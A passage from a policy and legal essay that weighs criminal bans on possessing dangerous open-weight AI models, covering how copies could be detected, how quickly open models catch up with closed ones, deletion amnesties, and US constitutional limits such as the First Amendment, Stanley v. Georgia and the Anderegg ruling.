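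All this makes it hard to prove in a criminal trial that a model exceeds a capability limit. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the greatest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release. Even a careful scientific judgment of "probably" is not enough to convict someone. If the law listed specific models instead, the jury would only have to decide whether the defendant had a listed model and knew it. Developers and users who thought the laboratory had made a mistake could challenge the listing in a separate hearing, where nobody would face prison.

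### Which copies the police could find

Suppose that possession carries 20 years in prison and the police find one holder in 1,000:

20 years × 0.001 = 0.02 years, or about a week.

A 2-year sentence with a one-in-100 chance of being caught carries the same expected punishment as a 20-year sentence with a one-in-1,000 chance, and the evidence discussed earlier suggests that it would deter people more. But raising the chance of detection tenfold would require a great deal of police work. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b alone had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Many of those were probably repeat downloads by the same companies and automated systems. Even if they came from only 100,000 different holders, the police would have to find 1,000 of them to reach one in 100.

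Some activity is visible to companies, which could give the police records under a court order:

- **Downloads.** A site may know which account or internet connection requested a file. It does not know what the person did with the file afterwards.
- **Hosting sites.** They can see who uploaded a model and who offers retrained versions.
- **Cloud providers.** They know who rents their computers and can notice unusually heavy use. Looking inside a customer's files is much more intrusive, because the customer may be a hospital.
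- **Large purchases of chips.** These can reveal someone who is equipping a data centre, as the earlier discussion of chip controls explained, but not someone who uses a computer he already owns.

Investigators would learn most from a hosting site's records of who published a dangerous version, because one publisher can supply thousands of people. Download records are weaker evidence because they don't show who plans to attack a hospital, and they might lead police to a researcher, a curious student or an employee who used a shared office connection.

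Records from cloud providers and chip sellers will also become less useful for finding who has a model of a given ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A model that runs on a home computer next year may therefore match one that needs a rented data centre today.

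The government would have to inspect private computers to find copies that people run at home. It could require every computer to run a program that searches for banned models, but that program would need access to people's files, including medical records, letters to lawyers and family photographs. A later government could use it to search for other things, such as political documents, and a security flaw in it could expose everyone's files at once.

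Even an accurate scanner could wrongly flag many households. Suppose that 20 million homes have a computer, 10,000 of them contain a banned model, and the scanner wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 20,000 innocent households, twice as many as actually have the model. If police followed up every report, most of the homes they visited would not have it.

Searching a particular person's computer because there is evidence that he plans a crime intrudes far less on privacy, but it also finds far fewer copies. If a government limits itself to such searches, the possession offence will mostly apply to people the police were already investigating for something else. That may be enough in the case of the man with the hospital plan, if he has threatened someone or scanned the hospital's network.

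### How soon the public gets the same abilities

Legislators have little time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its appearance in a model that anyone can download. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

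The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking. The upper end of AISI's 4-to-7-month estimate from July 2026 comes from tests on simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence. Epoch's hacking index gave 6 to 7 months in October, and Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months. These groups used different tests, so their similar results give some confidence in the size of the lag. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to get their best performance.

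These figures don't guarantee that open models will match a particular advance, but open models can already develop cyberattacks. Epoch reported on 29 October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Criminal law changes more slowly than open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Britain's offence on child abuse image generators had still not taken effect four months after Parliament passed it. If a legislature began drafting a ban only after a closed model demonstrated a dangerous ability, an open-weight model with a similar ability might well be available before the ban took effect. The law would then have to deal with people who had downloaded the model lawfully.

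### What to do about copies people already have

A new ban should punish people for keeping a listed model after a set date, not for having downloaded it when that was legal. The government could publish the model's name, require hosting sites to remove it and forbid further sharing, all on the same day. Existing holders could then have, say, 90 days to delete their copies. If downloads stayed legal during that period, the announcement would encourage people to get a copy while they could.

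Publishing a banned model's name in an official register would not be enough notice for a crime that carries prison. Hosting sites could write to every account that had downloaded the model, giving the deadline and explaining how to delete it. Someone who got his copy from a friend would not receive that message, so prosecutors should have to prove that he learned of the ban some other way. A warning might also push someone planning an attack to act sooner, which is a reason to warn everyone at once and to have investigators look first at anyone who has made threats.

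Some holders would need longer than 90 days. A clinic that uses the model for its records would have to find a replacement, test it and retrain its staff. It could apply for an extension or a licence, on condition that it kept the file secure. An old backup may also remain on a disk that the owner has forgotten. The offence should therefore apply only to people who know they still have the model, and anyone who finds an old copy should have a short time to delete it.

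Surrendering a file in an amnesty does little if the owner keeps another copy, and handing over the whole computer would mean losing everything else on it. For an ordinary downloaded model, deleting the file would be enough. The police should ask for a copy only when someone has retrained the model in a dangerous way, since the copy could help them recognise other versions. Anyone who came forward before the deadline would need a written promise that the government would not prosecute him for having had the model.

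A deletion period would also make possession better evidence of danger. In the earlier example, 980 hobbyists and 20 plotters have the same model, so 2% of holders are plotters. If 90% of the hobbyists delete it and all the plotters keep it, 98 hobbyists and 20 plotters remain, and about 17% of holders are plotters. Searching a remaining holder would then be more likely to prevent an attack, but about five in six would still be hobbyists who were never going to hurt anyone, including some who kept the model because they objected to being told to delete it.

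Officials would have to repeat the process for each important release. Between June and October 2026, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and then GLM-5.3 each ranked as the strongest open-weight model for hacking in at least one of these evaluations. If a government had banned GLM-5.2 on its release and allowed 90 days for deletion, someone who deleted it on the last day could have immediately switched to Kimi K3, unless the government had banned that too.

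## Would the United States Constitution allow a ban on possessing model weights?

Even a carefully drafted list of banned models would probably face a challenge in an American court. Congress could probably punish someone for keeping a model adapted for attacks if prosecutors had to prove that he meant to use it for a crime. A ban on keeping a general-purpose language model at home would be much easier to challenge. Both predictions are uncertain, because no American court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech.

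### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment bars Congress from restricting freedom of speech, and courts apply the same rule to the states. If weights are speech, a ban aimed at them might have to pass strict scrutiny, a test that requires the government to prove a compelling reason for the ban and restrict no more speech than necessary. If weights are only a tool, the government needs little more than a reasonable ground for the ban.

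The closest precedents come from a dispute over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to share the program or his paper about it. A federal appeals court ruled for him because cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. It left open whether the same applies to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The decision no longer has legal force, as Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the State Department then settled.

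In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs involved speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A government defending a ban on possessing hacking models would rely on *Corley*, although that order concerned distribution, not private possession.

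Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights. Engineers write those algorithms in programming languages, discuss them and teach them to students. Nobody writes the weights number by number or reads them to learn what someone else thinks, so they are more like object code. Rozenshtein agrees, and repeats the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that a new kind of padlock does not become speech just because handing it to someone may be the best way to teach him how it works.

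*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Paradis thinks algorithms are mostly instructions, which courts already let governments restrict fairly freely, while a language model's weights represent a huge collection of human speech. Developers choose and arrange that collection, much as an editor does. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis does not think it matters that people can't read weights, since they can't read the etchings on a CD either.

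The CD comparison is weaker than it looks because a CD player reproduces a recorded song, while a model can produce sentences and commands that nobody wrote. The argument about editing is better, but it applies to some models more than others. A developer's point of view matters a lot in a chatbot that answers questions about history, but very little in a copy that the man has retrained to break into a hospital. Paradis also limits his claim to language models. A model trained on protein folding, which might be more relevant to biological weapons, would get only the protection that scientific data gets.

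Courts have not settled whether even a chatbot's answers are speech. According to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that they were, and the case later settled. Scholars are also divided. Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, describe growing doubt that the output of machine-learning systems is speech, while Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* reports that two of the university's professors argue that the First Amendment covers algorithms that craft content.

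### Publishing a model and keeping one

A law that stops a developer from releasing weights raises the problem of prior restraint, in which the government prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that a direct order not to publish is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher say that the government can overcome this presumption only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think a licensing scheme for releasing models would have a better chance, even if weights were speech, because it can include procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required that film censors decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and that a court promptly review their decisions. A short pause on a model's release, followed by a hearing, comes much closer to meeting those conditions than an indefinite ban.

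A possession offence punishes the person who receives a model and does not directly stop anyone from publishing one, so the question is whether the recipient has a right to have it. The Supreme Court has often protected people who want to receive information. In 1965 it struck down a law that let the Post Office withhold a Chinese magazine, the *Peking Review*, until the addressee returned a card confirming that he wanted it. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) uses this case and others to argue that Americans have a right to receive a language model's answers. If courts extended that right to the weights themselves, Senator Hawley's proposed ban on importing Chinese AI would be very hard to defend.

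### Private possession at home

*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) is the main precedent on punishing people for what they keep at home. Officers searching Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal betting found three obscene films, and a Georgia court convicted him of possessing them. The First Amendment generally does not protect obscenity, a narrow legal category of sexual material, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state's power over obscenity did not extend to mere possession at home.

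The Court set a limit in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which concerned photographs of real children. It decided that Ohio could punish possession even at home because the state aimed to protect the children in the pictures and destroy the market that led people to abuse them, not to control what Osborne thought. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on computer-made images that involved no real child and were not necessarily obscene.

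Prosecutors say Steven Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, an image model he had installed on his laptop, to make obscene pictures of children who did not exist, and sent some to a minor. The Independent reported that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of which showed child sexual abuse. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin applied *Stanley* and dismissed the charge of possessing the images, but allowed the charges of producing them, distributing them and sending them to a minor.

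The government appealed and lost on 25 August 2026. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) wrote that *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* controlled the case, and that only the Supreme Court could change the limits set in those decisions. The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It covers Anderegg's possession at home and does not strike down the whole statute.

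Prosecutors had argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, support the market for real images and make real victims harder to identify. The court answered that the Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002 (full opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). The Supreme Court held then that the government may not ban speech because it "increases the chance an unlawful act will be committed" at some indefinite time. The main reason for punishing possession of a dangerous model is also that it makes a later crime more likely. If weights are fully protected speech, most of the proposed offences would therefore be hard to defend under the Constitution.

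The Supreme Court left room for a ban if the government could prove a much stronger and more direct connection between the speech and the crime. In Anderegg's case, prosecutors mostly repeated the arguments from 2002. To defend a ban on a hacking model, the government could offer test results showing what the model can do. Those results would be better evidence of danger, but they would not show that a particular owner was likely to attack anyone.

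### From an image to a tool

Prosecutors charged Anderegg over the images, not over Stable Diffusion or the components he had added so that it could generate the images he wanted. The appeals court therefore had no reason to decide whether *Stanley* protects possession of a tool.

Barthold thinks the case supports a right to use a language model in the privacy of one's home. Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument. He notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though its object code is not itself protected, because people have a right to play the game. Similarly, a ban on sharing weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Rozenshtein's response to this concern is that most users don't need the weights, but that doesn't address the clinic with confidential records.

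The best argument against extending *Stanley* much further is in a footnote to the opinion, where the Court said that governments could still ban possession of narcotics, guns and stolen goods. It also suggested that governments might have compelling reasons to punish possession of some documents, such as defence secrets. A model that its owner uses to read and write is more like Stanley's films than a gun, but a copy retrained to take over a hospital's network is closer to the gun. Its danger comes from what it does to other people's computers, not from the ideas it gives its owner.

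The result also depends on whether the law punishes keeping the model or acquiring it. After *Stanley*, the Supreme Court held that people have no right to import obscene films, even for private use, or to carry them across state lines. So a person may keep an obscene film at home, but the government can punish whoever supplied it. Every entry in the table is a prediction that applies the same reasoning to weights.

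| How courts might treat weights | Ban on publishing | Ban on acquiring | Ban on keeping at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fully protected speech | Presumed invalid, unless it is a licensing scheme with quick review | Must pass strict scrutiny | Must pass strict scrutiny |
| Like obscene films | Probably valid | Probably valid | Invalid without a compelling reason |
| As a tool | Probably valid | Probably valid | Probably valid |

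If courts treated model weights like obscene films, the Sanders–Casar ban on acquiring superintelligence would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a ban on possessing it. But the Sanders–Casar ban, like Hawley's import ban, would not cover copies that people already had.

Congress could probably copy part of Britain's offence on child abuse image generators. The charge of producing obscene images survived in Anderegg's case, so a model adapted to make such images is still a tool for a crime. The British offence also covers tools for making images that are not obscene under American law, and *Free Speech Coalition* would make that part hard to defend where no real child is involved.

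A generator trained on photographs of real victims might come under *Osborne* instead. In a separate opinion, Judge Lee and one colleague noted that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image models. Demand for AI images might therefore increase demand for real ones, although the judges said they had too little evidence to decide. They asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law.

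### Knowing what is forbidden

A criminal law can also be unconstitutional because it is too vague. Ordinary people must be able to understand what it forbids, and it must not leave police and prosecutors free to decide for themselves whom to punish. This rule applies even if weights are not speech.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A ban on any model that someone "could" easily modify to create a serious risk would have a similar fault, since a jury would have to imagine the modification, the person making it and the likely result. The Court did not object to laws that apply a standard of risk to a defendant's actual conduct, so an offence based on what he did with his own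 copy would be more likely to survive a challenge.

A ban that uses words like "adapted for" an attack is less likely to be struck down as vague. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a local rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, even though some of them, such as pipes, might also be suitable for tobacco. It added that requiring proof of knowledge can make a law less vague. However, the rule carried only fines, and courts demand more precision when a person could go to prison.

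A public list of banned models would solve most of the vagueness problem but raise another, because an agency would be deciding what counts as a crime. Cato Institute's *Congress Can’t Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes* describes the case of Gregory Pheasant, whom officers arrested for riding a dirt bike without a taillight on federal land. An agency had written the taillight rule, and Pheasant argued that only Congress could create such a crime. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court did not. Cato complains that courts are much more lenient when a law gives too much freedom to an agency than when it gives too much to the police.

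Under the lenient approach, a list would probably survive. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's similar power to add new drugs temporarily to the list of banned substances. Congress had told him what to consider and required him to find an imminent hazard to public safety. Congress could do the same for models by writing the danger threshold into the statute and leaving the laboratory to decide only which models cross it. That would also protect the list if the Supreme Court later became stricter.

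### Montana's right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in 2025, protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes, and it defines those resources broadly enough to include software and machine learning. Any state restriction on them must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test close to strict scrutiny. Because the test applies whether or not weights are speech, a Montanan charged under a state ban on possessing them could use the act even if all his First Amendment arguments failed.

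The protection covers only lawful purposes, so it would not help the man once he planned to attack the hospital. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal or override it when passing a possession offence.

Montana's act would not bind Congress, because valid federal law overrides state law. Federal agents could arrest someone in Montana for possessing a banned model even if state law protected him. But Congress cannot order state police to enforce a federal ban, so Montana could leave enforcement to federal agents, as some states have done with cannabis.

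Congress needs a constitutional power to create the offence, and it usually relies on its power over commerce between states. That requirement would rarely protect a defendant. In Anderegg's case, prosecutors planned to show that his computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet, and they could prove much the same about almost anyone who has model weights.

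### Which offence would be safest in court?

The constitutionally safest offence would cover only models adapted for a serious crime, and would require proof that the holder knew of the adaptation and intended to use the model for such a crime. Requiring criminal intent would distinguish the holder from someone reading or experimenting in private, and would mean he had fair warning that he was breaking the law. Even if a court ruled that weights were speech, the government could argue that it was punishing preparation for an attack.

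A law against knowingly possessing a model named on a public list would be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because it would also punish hobbyists who only wanted to talk to the model at home, the defendants most like Stanley. The government's case would be strongest for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

The offence most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge would punish anyone who recklessly kept a language model above some loosely defined level of ability. A defendant could argue that it restricts speech, intrudes into his home and is too vague to understand, and he would need to win only one of those arguments. Lawyers who want to establish a right to use AI would probably choose someone like him for their test case. Dean Ball, who argued for regulating companies instead of models, has already asked what facts would best show that creating, distributing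 and using advanced AI is protected expression. Zvi quotes his post in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.
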